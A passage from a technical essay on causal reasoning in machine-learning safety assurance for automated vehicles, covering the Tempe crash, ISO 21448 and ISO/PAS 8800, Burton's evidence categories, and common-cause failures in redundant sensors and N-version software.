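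Other verdicts depend on what counts as normal. Suppose a manufacturer allows a car to drive in fog only because it has a radar, and one foggy night the radar prevents a collision. Without the radar, the car would have stayed in the garage and nobody would have been in danger. All three versions make the radar a cause of the safe outcome, because they let us hold "the car drives in fog" fixed while removing the radar. Halpern (2008) concludes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that structural equations alone cannot settle such questions, and adds a theory of what is normal. In a later form of the theory, the analyst disregards imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as a car without radar setting out in fog.

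The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its neglect of complacency among the contributing factors. The but-for test does not rank causes in this way. The operator's behaviour stands out as the cause if the standard is Uber's rules, because it was abnormal under them. But her inattention was predictable given how people usually behave when they supervise reliable automation, and by that standard the decision to depend on her stands out instead. The NTSB's report contains the evidence for both readings.

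The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims to have found *the* cause of an accident, but it is much weaker against the separate counterfactuals. The car could have stopped if the operator had braked hard three seconds before impact, whatever we regard as normal. To revise a safety case, engineers need to know which changes would have prevented the collision, and they usually don't need to rank the causes.

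### Adding the accident to the model

In the Tempe crash, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly misclassified her. This finding should worry a modeller most, because the initial causal graph ran from low light to a missed pedestrian to the hazard and had no path for a pedestrian who was detected but misclassified. A revised graph needs a variable for whether the classification stays stable, with an arrow to the predicted path. It also needs an arrow from the reliability of the automation to the operator's attention. An engineer who treated the operator as an independent barrier would have overlooked that the operator pays less attention, and so becomes a weaker barrier, as the software improves.

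One accident is very weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if all those trips were comparable, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of fatal collisions would run from about one in 2 million trips to one in 9,000.

Uber's simulation with the later software can serve in a safety case as evidence that the car would now avoid this pedestrian on this road. To support a broader claim, engineers would have to rerun the scene with one change at a time, and then vary her speed, her clothing and what she was pushing.

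## Sorting the evidence for a learned component along the path from cause to failure

The car in Tempe struck a pedestrian although its sensors had detected her and its software did what Uber's engineers had designed it to do. The car industry's older safety standard, the ISO 26262 series, offers little help with such accidents because it addresses faults, on the assumption that a car is safe if it behaves as intended. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously without such a fault. ISO considers the problem particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

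### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO (2022) divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. Uber's software had an insufficiency of specification because nobody had provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A camera that cannot see through thick fog has a performance insufficiency, and the fog is the triggering condition. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, describes triggering conditions in *Automotive Industry Insights* as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event.

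An insufficiency in one part of the car does not always make the car dangerous. When a triggering condition activates it, the part produces what ISO calls an output insufficiency, which contributes to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with output insufficiencies elsewhere. ISO's example is a motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive while one condition makes the assistant steer wrongly and another keeps the camera from noticing the inattention. A fault tree would show these three events as inputs to an AND gate.

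A car's detector that learned from photographs can fail while every part works, so a technician who inspected the car afterwards would find nothing to replace. Suppose the training photographs show thousands of people walking and standing but only a handful crouching, and a woman crouches in the lane to pick up a dropped bag. The camera takes a sharp picture, the processor multiplies correctly, and the stored weights are exactly those that training produced, but the network classifies the road as empty.

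ISO concedes that one could call such a weakness a systematic fault, but treats it separately because it needs different safety measures. For example, a second processor running the same network would protect against a hardware fault, but it too would fail to detect the crouching woman.

ISO defines a functional insufficiency as a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour or leaves the car unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. Engineers can call a weakness a "potential functional insufficiency" until someone has established that it can contribute to either outcome. Dropping the word "potential" therefore makes a causal claim, which needs evidence.

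### From training data to an unsafe action

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies the older chain from fault to error to failure to components that learn from labelled examples. He distinguishes the trained model, here the network, from the ML system (ML stands for machine learning). The ML system also includes the training data and the post-processing, meaning any program that checks or corrects the network's output. His causal model looks roughly like this:

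```
limits of data
or architecture → insufficiency ──┐
                                  ├─→ model error ──┐
               triggering input ──┘                 ├─→ unsafe action
                            failed compensation ────┘
```

For the crouching woman, the links are:

1. Limits of the data or architecture: the training pictures include too few crouching people.
2. Insufficiency: the network is poor at recognising people with a low, rounded outline.
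3. Triggering input: the camera supplies pictures of a woman crouching 30 metres ahead.
4. Model error: the network reports no pedestrian.
5. Failed compensation: the post-processing compares this result with the radar's, but dismisses the weak radar echo as a drain cover.
6. Unsafe action: the system reports a clear lane, and the car keeps going.

The model error requires both the insufficiency and the trigger, and the unsafe action requires both the error and the failed compensation. Engineers can therefore break the chain by collecting pictures of crouching people, keeping the car away from the market square or improving the radar check. Burton leaves out faults in the processor and in conventional software, which the older standards already cover.

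### The safety contract and the failure rate

"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. As Burton points out, the requirement has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and with how much of her hidden the system must detect her, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate. He writes the result as a safety contract:

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

I is the set of possible inputs, and M_S(i) is the ML system's output for input i. The contract requires that whenever an input satisfies the assumptions A, the output satisfies the guarantees G. For the car, each input might be a sequence of three pictures. A might require that the pedestrian is within 60 metres and at least half visible, and G might require that the system finds her in at least one of the three pictures.

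Nobody can check every input, so Burton replaces "always" with a probability:

Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G / Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i within the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to operate. The left side is the probability that the system keeps its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability that developers may accept. In ISO's broader usage, an acceptance criterion can also be one accident per so many kilometres, or a comparison, such as one between the unwanted steering of a lane-keeping assistant and a sideways gust of wind.

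The probabilities P(i) are unknown, so testers count failures instead:

λ = number of measured inputs that satisfy A but not G / number of measured inputs that satisfy A

The system passes if 1 − λ > AC, where λ is the measured failure rate and AC is the acceptance criterion. Every test input has the same weight in λ, which can badly distort the result. The camera from the opening example misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in good light and 10 per cent in low light, or 2.8 per cent overall on the road, where 20 per cent of cases are in low light. If only 5 per cent of the test pictures show low light, λ is 1.45 per cent, and if half of them do, λ is 5.5 per cent. If AC is 0.98, the camera should fail, but it would pass on the first set of pictures.

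Burton acknowledges the simplification and asks testers to choose inputs that reflect the expected distribution in operation, and to include edge cases, which are more likely to reveal failures. A single count cannot serve both purposes, because every added edge case moves the test set away from that distribution. Testers would have to report the edge cases separately or give them less weight.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do use weights. They estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input by combining evidence of its robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The robustness evidence is based on the share of slightly altered versions of an input that the classifier gets wrong. They tried the approach on simulated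 underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The weighted estimate is only as good as the operational profile, and Burton doubts that anyone can characterise the distribution of inputs perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving.

### The distance a test fleet would have to drive

Direct measurement of the ML system's failure rate is the first of Burton's four categories of evidence, and it bears on the last link of the chain, the unsafe action. Its great advantage is that it counts failures from every cause, including causes no engineer has thought of. If testers could measure the rate precisely enough before release, they would hardly need the other categories.

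Suppose the acceptance criterion for the whole car is an average of at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving a distance d without one is e^(−d/m), where m is the average distance between collisions. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that m is at least 3.85 million kilometres, the manufacturer has to drive far enough that a worse car would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

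e^(−d/3.85 million) = 0.05, so d = 3.85 million × ln 20 ≈ 11.5 million km

The same factor of about three gave the 30,000 test encounters for a miss rate of one in 10,000. One car travelling non-stop at 50 km/h would need 26 years to cover the distance, and a hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need almost eight months. If one collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 18 million kilometres.

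A good car may also fail the test. A car that averages 7.7 million kilometres between collisions is twice as safe as the criterion requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 11.5 million kilometres without a collision. After each retraining, the manufacturer can count the earlier kilometres only by arguing that the new network is no worse than the old one.

Large fleets do cover such distances once they are in service. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's driverless cars drove 20.9 million miles (almost 34 million kilometres) in Phoenix in 2024. Waymo reports 0.28 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or one every 5.7 million kilometres, compared with 1.63 per million miles for its human benchmark. These crash rates are the company's own figures, but they show that direct measurement is feasible for fairly rare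 events.

The measurement comes too late to inform the decision to put the first cars on the road. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) treat this as a major concern with automated vehicles, since nobody can give meaningful quantitative assurance that the vehicles are as safe as society requires until they have been used extensively. They propose that a manufacturer expand operation cautiously and use the record of safe driving to support each expansion. The first deployment still needs some other justification, which Burton's remaining categories are meant to help provide.

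### Evidence from earlier in the chain

| Category of evidence | Link it bears on | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measured failure rate | Unsafe action | Share of test encounters in which the system breaks its contract |
| 2. Properties of the model | Insufficiency, and the errors that triggering inputs produce | Miss rate for crouching people |
| 3. Operation-time measures | From model error to unsafe action | Share of missed pedestrians whom a radar check recovers |
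| 4. Design-time measures | From data and architecture to insufficiency | More training pictures of crouching people |

Category 2 concerns the network alone. Burton includes how errors are distributed over the inputs, which situations trigger them, and how robust the network is to small changes such as sensor noise. The distribution matters because errors can be more dangerous in one network than in another with the same average error rate. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of pedestrian appearances across a series of pictures. If the first misses each pedestrian in every tenth picture, a simple program can fill the gaps from the pictures before and after. If the second detects the same nine pedestrians in every picture and always misses the tenth, the program has no detections of that pedestrian to work from.

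Burton also distinguishes missed pedestrians from phantom ones. Misses may be harder to detect in post-processing and may also do more harm. He therefore suggests that developers might accept some scattered phantoms in return for fewer misses, and he thinks the usual benchmark scores, which combine both kinds of error, have limited use for safety.

Burton's introspective measures include heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the network's answer. He notes that they may not directly measure anything that leads to a failure, though they can increase confidence in other analyses.

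Category 3 covers safety measures that work while the car is driving. One program may recognise pictures that are unfamiliar to the network, and another may reject impossible outputs, such as a pedestrian who jumps ten metres from one picture to the next. A radar may repeat part of the task independently. Slowing down in bad weather also belongs here, although it acts outside the ML system and so changes the requirements on that system.

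The diagnostic coverage of such a measure is the proportion of model errors that it detects. Burton asks for a separate figure for each class of error. A single overall figure can hide poor coverage of one class. In 10,000 encounters, our camera misses 200 pedestrians in low light and 80 in good light. Suppose a new radar detects 98 per cent of the first group but only 70 per cent of the second, many of whom are half hidden behind parked cars. Its overall coverage is 90 per cent, or 252 of the 280 pedestrians, which leaves 28 cases in which the car keeps going.

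The developers now add night pictures to the training data, which halves the misses in low light and reduces the camera's total misses from 280 pedestrians to 180. The radar fails to catch 26 of these, rather than the 18 expected at the earlier coverage of 90 per cent, because the retraining removed mainly errors that the radar would have caught anyway. The overall coverage has fallen to about 86 per cent, although the radar is unchanged.

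For each property k of the network, Burton therefore sets two thresholds. The evidence E_k from a test sample S_k must reach a validation target VT_k, and the operation-time measures must reach a diagnostic coverage DC_k:

E_k(S_k, M_M) ≥ VT_k and OT_k(S_k, M_M) ≥ DC_k, for every k ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

M_M is the trained model, and OT_k is the proportion of errors of class k that the operation-time measures detect. The "ind" on the arrow means that the inference is inductive, so meeting the thresholds makes it reasonable to believe that the system meets its acceptance criterion but does not prove it.

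If the argument is still too weak, developers turn to the design-time measures of category 4. They can improve the training data, choose another architecture, tune the network or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive. Meeting a data requirement does not guarantee a better network, so Burton relies on categories 1 and 2 to check whether a design-time measure worked. He expects developers to repeat the cycle several times and, for many applications, to reach a convincing argument only if they require less of the component.

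### Four rows for a pedestrian detector

Burton illustrates the analysis with a table for pedestrian detection. Four of its rows, slightly simplified, are:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure (metric) | Operation-time measure (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification | Balanced training set (coverage of a model of the operational design domain) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
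| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to altered inputs) | Robustness certificates (size of change they cover) |
| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated outputs | Temperature scaling (remaining error rate) | None |
| Phantom pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Shift in the distribution of inputs | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (diagnostic coverage) |

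The case of the crouching woman belongs in the first row. The developers list the postures, kinds of clothing and light conditions that the car will meet, and check that the training set covers them. This check measures only the training set, so they also need to test how often the retrained network misses crouching people. The radar comparison then has to catch enough of the people the network still misses.

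The measures in the second row would not help the crouching pedestrian. In adversarial training, developers add pictures slightly altered to mislead the network. A robustness certificate guarantees that no alteration up to a certain size will change the network's answer for a given picture. But a picture of a crouching person differs more than slightly from a picture of a walking one, so a network could have excellent certificates for all its pictures of walking pedestrians and still miss her. Someone who filed the certificates under "missed pedestrians" might count them as evidence for both rows.

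Temperature scaling adjusts the network's confidence scores so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the objects it detects with a confidence of 0.8 are really there. Burton lists no operation-time measure in this row, so the design-time measure has to be good enough by itself. The last row relies instead on an operation-time measure. If a town installs a new type of parking meter after training has finished, and the network misclassifies the meters as people, the argument depends entirely on the program that recognises unfamiliar pictures. An assessor can see from the table where the argument depends on a single measure, which would be harder to notice in a pile of test reports.

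### The limits of the sorting

Burton calls the inductive step a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible, but his formula doesn't show how large it is. If nobody thought of crouching people, the table has no entry for them, and the network can reach every validation target while failing to detect any of them. Direct measurement would include those failures only if they were frequent enough. When a cause produces one failure in 100,000 encounters, a test of 30,000 encounters will miss it about three times out of four.

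A metric may also have little to do with failures. Burton requires developers to argue for a clear correlation between the property they measure and the safety-relevant failures that remain. But even a strong correlation may not be enough once developers optimise for the metric. Suppose that among ten earlier detectors, those that coped best with sensor noise also missed the fewest pedestrians. The teams' budgets may be a confounder, since a richer team can buy more training pictures and spend more time on noise. If so, an eleventh team that trains its detector only to withstand noise would improve the metric without finding more pedestrians. To justify a change to the detector, engineers need to know how that intervention affects failures.

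They cannot calculate that effect from Burton's model, because it has no structural equations. The model connects a balanced training set to better generalisation, but they can't use it to work out how many fewer misses another 1,000 pictures would bring, or whether the money would be better spent on the radar. His formula doesn't connect its thresholds by arithmetic either. In our example, we could multiply the misses in each class by the share that the radar fails to recover and add up the results. Burton leaves this step inside the inductive arrow, along with the uncertainty that no calculation could remove.

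Burton presents the formulas as an inspiration for more rigorous work, and the paper reports no experiment. With his scheme, an assessor can see which part of the causal chain a piece of evidence concerns and which parts have no evidence. To work out how much safer the car will become, an engineer has to add a quantitative model, such as the causal Bayesian network of Gansch and colleagues, and find the probabilities for it.

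### What ISO/PAS 8800 adopted

Burton ended by proposing that the standards then in preparation refer to a causal model of this kind. One of them appeared in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is less established than a full international standard. The introduction proposes a causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies in an AI system, and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures for reducing risk. One section describes a cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes. The chapter on assurance arguments covers categories of evidence and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

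The specification therefore adopted Burton's central proposal, a causal model as the basis for requirements. Its section headings also resemble the plan of his paper, but they are not enough to show that its categories of evidence are his four. ISO sets no general failure rate for AI systems. It considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-changing for detailed requirements on the process or product, so it concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project.

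*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, lists some of the specification's requirements and applies them to an example. One of them links safety requirements to the causal model. Developers must trace each refined safety requirement either to something they were given, such as a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible influence on, or root cause of, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They must also report any part of the input space where the component does not meet its requirements, so that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle can respond.

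### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins, who also helped formulate the 4+1 principles, follows a network that detects British road signs. The analysis begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers consider how many signs the car will meet, how often the camera takes a picture and how quickly the car can stop, and arrive at three requirements for the component:

- SR1: it detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames (single pictures from the video) in which a sign is within 80 metres.
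- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it reports none, with a probability of more than 99 per cent per frame.
- SR3: it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures make sense only if a later program combines the frames. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a component that only just meets SR2 could report a phantom stop sign about 18 times a minute. SR1 is an average, so a component could meet it and still miss one stop sign in twenty in every frame. To derive a limit on missed signs from SR1, engineers need category 2 evidence about whether misses occur in many consecutive frames.

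For training and testing, Hawkins combines the three requirements in one score, the mean average precision (mAP), which must be at least 0.90. It reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes match the signs. Burton distrusts this kind of composite score. Hawkins asks developers to justify the threshold by showing that a box too inaccurate to count as correct in the mAP also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety claim needs the converse, that a box which breaks the limit counts as an error in the mAP. Even then, the mAP could reach 0.90 while too many boxes break the limit.

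The network must reach the same score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data must include every viable combination. The published levels allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data set has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class. Even if many of these combinations never occur, the original pictures cannot cover the rest evenly. The developers in the example add synthetic rain, fog and glare where they have too few real pictures.

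The pictures come from Germany. The developers remove signs that do not apply in Britain, and they accept a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. Removing German signs does not add any missing British ones, and most of the remaining signs probably stand on the right-hand side of the road. This matters if the network has learned to use a sign's position in the picture, and the data requirements cannot show whether it has that insufficiency.

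If we sort the evidence by Burton's links, the gaps are easy to see:

| Link | Evidence in the stop-sign case |
|---|---|
| From data and architecture to insufficiency | Checks of five data requirements, and a log that justifies the design choices |
| Insufficiency and triggering inputs | mAP scores, and a test with synthetic haze |
| From model error to unsafe action | Rejection of bad images and use of other sensor channels, with no figure for diagnostic coverage |
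| Unsafe action | A limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles, with no measurement of the complete system |

The case covers a single iteration and does not address every requirement of the specification, so the gaps are not a mistake. But a manufacturer who stopped here would be making a claim about the end of the causal chain with evidence mainly about its first half.

People who had not developed the network prepared the verification data, with extra pictures of conditions that are hard for human drivers. In the haze test, the selected network kept its mAP at 0.90 or above until the artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5. The aim was a component that can spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To compare the two, engineers would need to know what density of real fog corresponds to a haze of 0.5 and how well drivers see signs in it. They would also need to know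 how often such fog occurs and whether the program that rejects bad images recognises it. If the answers are unfavourable, one option Hawkins suggests is to let the car drive only up to a certain level of fog, which would keep the triggering condition away from a network that still has the insufficiency.

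## Common causes in redundant channels and in separate pieces of evidence

In the stop-sign case, the car relies on other sensor channels when its network misses a sign. A backup channel helps most if it fails on different occasions from the main one. When a single condition disables several channels at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures can make a system far less reliable than engineers would expect from the channels' separate failure rates. Separate pieces of evidence can also fail together, because a mistake in a data set's labels can spoil every test that uses them.

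### Camera and radar in heavy rain

In the earlier fault tree, the camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and the radar 2 per cent, so both miss the same pedestrian in 0.02 per cent of encounters if they fail independently. Suppose now that 5 per cent of encounters happen in heavy rain, in which the camera misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and the radar 20 per cent. To keep the averages at 1 and 2 per cent, the rates in other weather must be:

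- Camera: (0.01 − 0.05 × 0.10) / 0.95 = 0.53 per cent
- Radar: (0.02 − 0.05 × 0.20) / 0.95 = 1.05 per cent

If the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, then

P(both miss) = 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.0053 × 0.0105 ≈ 0.00105

Both sensors miss the pedestrian in about 0.105 per cent of encounters, five times what the rate would be if their failures were independent. With the fusion program's failures included, the car misses between 11 and 12 pedestrians in 10,000 instead of 3. Heavy rain accounts for 5 per cent of the encounters but 95 per cent of the cases in which both sensors miss.

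The causal graph is: camera misses ← rain → radar misses, so rain is a confounder. In general,

P(both miss) = c × r + Cov(c_w, r_w)

where c and r are the average miss rates, c_w and r_w are the rates in weather w, and the covariance is positive if the camera tends to do badly in the same weather as the radar. It can also be negative. Suppose a third of encounters happen at night, when the camera misses 2 per cent and the radar 1 per cent, and that by day the camera misses 0.5 per cent and the radar 2.5 per cent. The averages are again 1 and 2 per cent, but both sensors miss in only 0.015 per cent of encounters, which is better than independence.

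The covariance also affects which improvement is worth making. Engineers could halve the radar's misses in heavy rain or halve its misses in all other weather. Either change lowers its average miss rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, so the two are equally useful if independence is assumed. In the model with rain, the improvement in heavy rain reduces the joint misses by 47 per cent, while the improvement in other weather reduces them by less than 3 per cent.

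### The beta-factor

Engineers who lack data on individual causes often use one number for all of them. In the beta-factor model, β is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from causes which disable every channel together. For two identical channels that each fail with probability Q,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, common causes contribute 0.1 per cent and coincidence contributes 0.008 per cent. Adding a third channel as a further backup would make coincidence negligible but leave the 0.1 per cent unchanged, and the system can't fail less often than βQ however many channels the engineers add.

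Although the camera and radar are not identical, we can calculate that about 9 per cent of the camera's misses would have to come from a common cause to produce the 0.105 per cent. An engineer who used that figure for a town without heavy rain would predict that both sensors miss in 0.051 per cent of encounters, while the model with rain gives 0.0055 per cent. The beta-factor depends on how common each condition was where the engineers measured it, but the formula has no variable for those conditions.

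### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two copies of the same program fail on the same inputs, so copying software does not protect against its design faults. In N-version programming, several teams therefore write their own programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to the success of redundant hardware. Engineers generally accept that hardware failures from physical wear are independent, but they cannot infer from this that programmers make independent mistakes.

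Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

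The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

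Some programmers had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared mistake did not always produce many joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but the failures coincided on only eight inputs.

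Algirdas Avižienis, who was lead author on the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found hardly any identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the programmers had tested their work before the 200 tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in any of their critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also point out that the Los Angeles study counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not show that programs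 fail independently.

The most useful evidence in this dispute is a later NASA experiment, in which the developers of 20 programs used a method closely related to the one used in Los Angeles. Those programs did not fail independently either. A better process may still reduce joint failures, but as Knight and Leveson say, a controlled experiment would have to show this.

Voting is still useful. Among the 27 programs, a vote of three cut the average failure rate from 700 to 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly 40. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and their programs had at most about a thousand lines.

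Cost used to discourage people from repeating experiments with multiple versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started to experiment with many versions written from one specification. If a single model writes all the versions and misreads part of the specification, every version may have the same fault.

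### Why independent programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that the developers might have written. It measures how difficult the input is. Two independently written programs both fail on this input with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

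P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (E(θ))² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programs developed independently fail independently only in that case, and otherwise their joint failure rate is higher than the product of their individual failure rates.

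Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard and each makes 7 per cent of programs fail, while the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.07 per cent, as in the experiment. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.000049, a hundred times the figure under independence. Once one program has failed, we know that the input was hard, so the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.07 to 7 per cent.

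The experimental results fit a milder version. On average, a pair of the 27 programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million. The model gives this figure if about 4 per cent of inputs are hard and each hard input causes just under 2 per cent of programs to fail. A difficulty that hardly anyone would notice in a single program can therefore remove most of the benefit of adding a second program.

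The graph has the same shape as the one for rain, with the input as the common cause. For channels of different kinds, we replace the variance with the covariance of their difficulties. A camera and a radar can fail together less often than independent channels would, as in the example of day and night, but channels built by two teams that use the same method on the same problem cannot.

The reasoning also applies to neural networks if θ(x) is the probability that a network trained by a given process misses pedestrian x. Training two networks on separately collected pictures is like hiring two programmers. If people rarely lie on the road, both collections will contain few pictures of people doing so, and such a person will probably be hard for both networks to detect.

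### Two votes out of three

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The method uses redundancy because testing the complete car would otherwise take impossibly long. In a simplified design, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and it makes an emergency stop if at least two of them detect an obstacle, so a single false alarm or miss is not enough to cause a stop or prevent one.

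Suppose that in 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which prevents a sensor with a clean record from getting a rate of zero. The estimates are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss with probability

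p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The team would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, so the design has cut the required data by a factor of about 100.

The saving in trials grows as the target becomes stricter. In another of their examples, a vehicle stopped between two lanes partly blocks the car's lane, and the car may fail in at most 5 out of 10 million such cases. Testing the whole system would take about 2 million trials without a failure. With three equally good and independent channels, each would need a miss rate of about 1 in 2,450. The same formula gives that rate after about 2,450 trials without a miss, which reduces the number of trials by a factor of about 800.

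The assumption of independence accounts for almost all of this saving. In the example with 1,000 encounters, the average miss rate is about 0.2 per cent. If only 1 per cent of those misses had a cause that makes all three sensors miss, this cause alone would produce one failure in 50,000 encounters, nearly twice the calculated total. If the share were 10 per cent, the cause would produce one failure in 5,000 encounters, 18 times the calculated total. Even then, the team would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such failure in its 1,000 encounters.

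The team would need about as many encounters to measure joint failures that rare as to test the complete car. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion for redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

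A test of moderate size can still expose strong dependence. In 10,000 encounters, our camera misses about 100 pedestrians and our radar about 200. If their misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian about 2 times, and more than 6 would be very unlikely. With heavy rain as a common cause, both miss the same pedestrian 10 or 11 times. An engineer can run the same comparison on two neural networks without knowing why they fail.

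Werling and colleagues assume in a first analysis that the channels fail independently, then try to replace that assumption. BMW removes some common causes by using three sensor principles and separate training data. For the rest, engineers draw a graph for each dangerous scenario, with arrows from cause to effect, and estimate failure rates separately for each state of a common cause. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so the engineers estimate their performance on stationary objects separately. Teams on a test track vary conditions such as rain and speed to find out what affects each channel. A condition that affects several channels stays in the model even if its effect is weak.

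They prefer this to a beta-factor, which they consider hard to estimate from such rare failures. But splitting the data leaves fewer encounters for each estimate. If 50 of the 1,000 encounters take place in heavy rain and no sensor misses anyone in them, the formula still gives each sensor a miss rate of 1/52 in rain. At least two sensors would then miss in about 0.11 per cent of rainy encounters. Rain would contribute 0.000055 to the overall probability, five times the total calculated under independence. The team therefore has to collect many more encounters in the rain, which is one reason for using a test track.

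Common causes can also connect components that do different jobs. Rain shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so late detection tends to coincide with poor braking. In the example of the blocked lane, a first simulation estimated the risk at about ten times the permitted total. The main reason was the car's speed, which shortened the detection distance of all three channels and lengthened the braking distance. Improving one sensor would have left the other two with the same problem. The engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which reduces the effect of speed on both detection and braking.

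The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and BMW itself says that the cars on the road are performing within expected norms. An outsider can still check the reasoning, under which how much less test data the company needs depends on how well its engineers have identified the common causes.

### Two tests with the same labels

Testers can also treat two results as independent when they are not. Suppose we think a new detector has a 20 per cent chance of being bad at finding crouching people. A good detector always passes the test. A bad one passes by luck 5 per cent of the time if the labels on the test pictures are correct. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the labelling team overlooked crouching people, in which case every detector passes.

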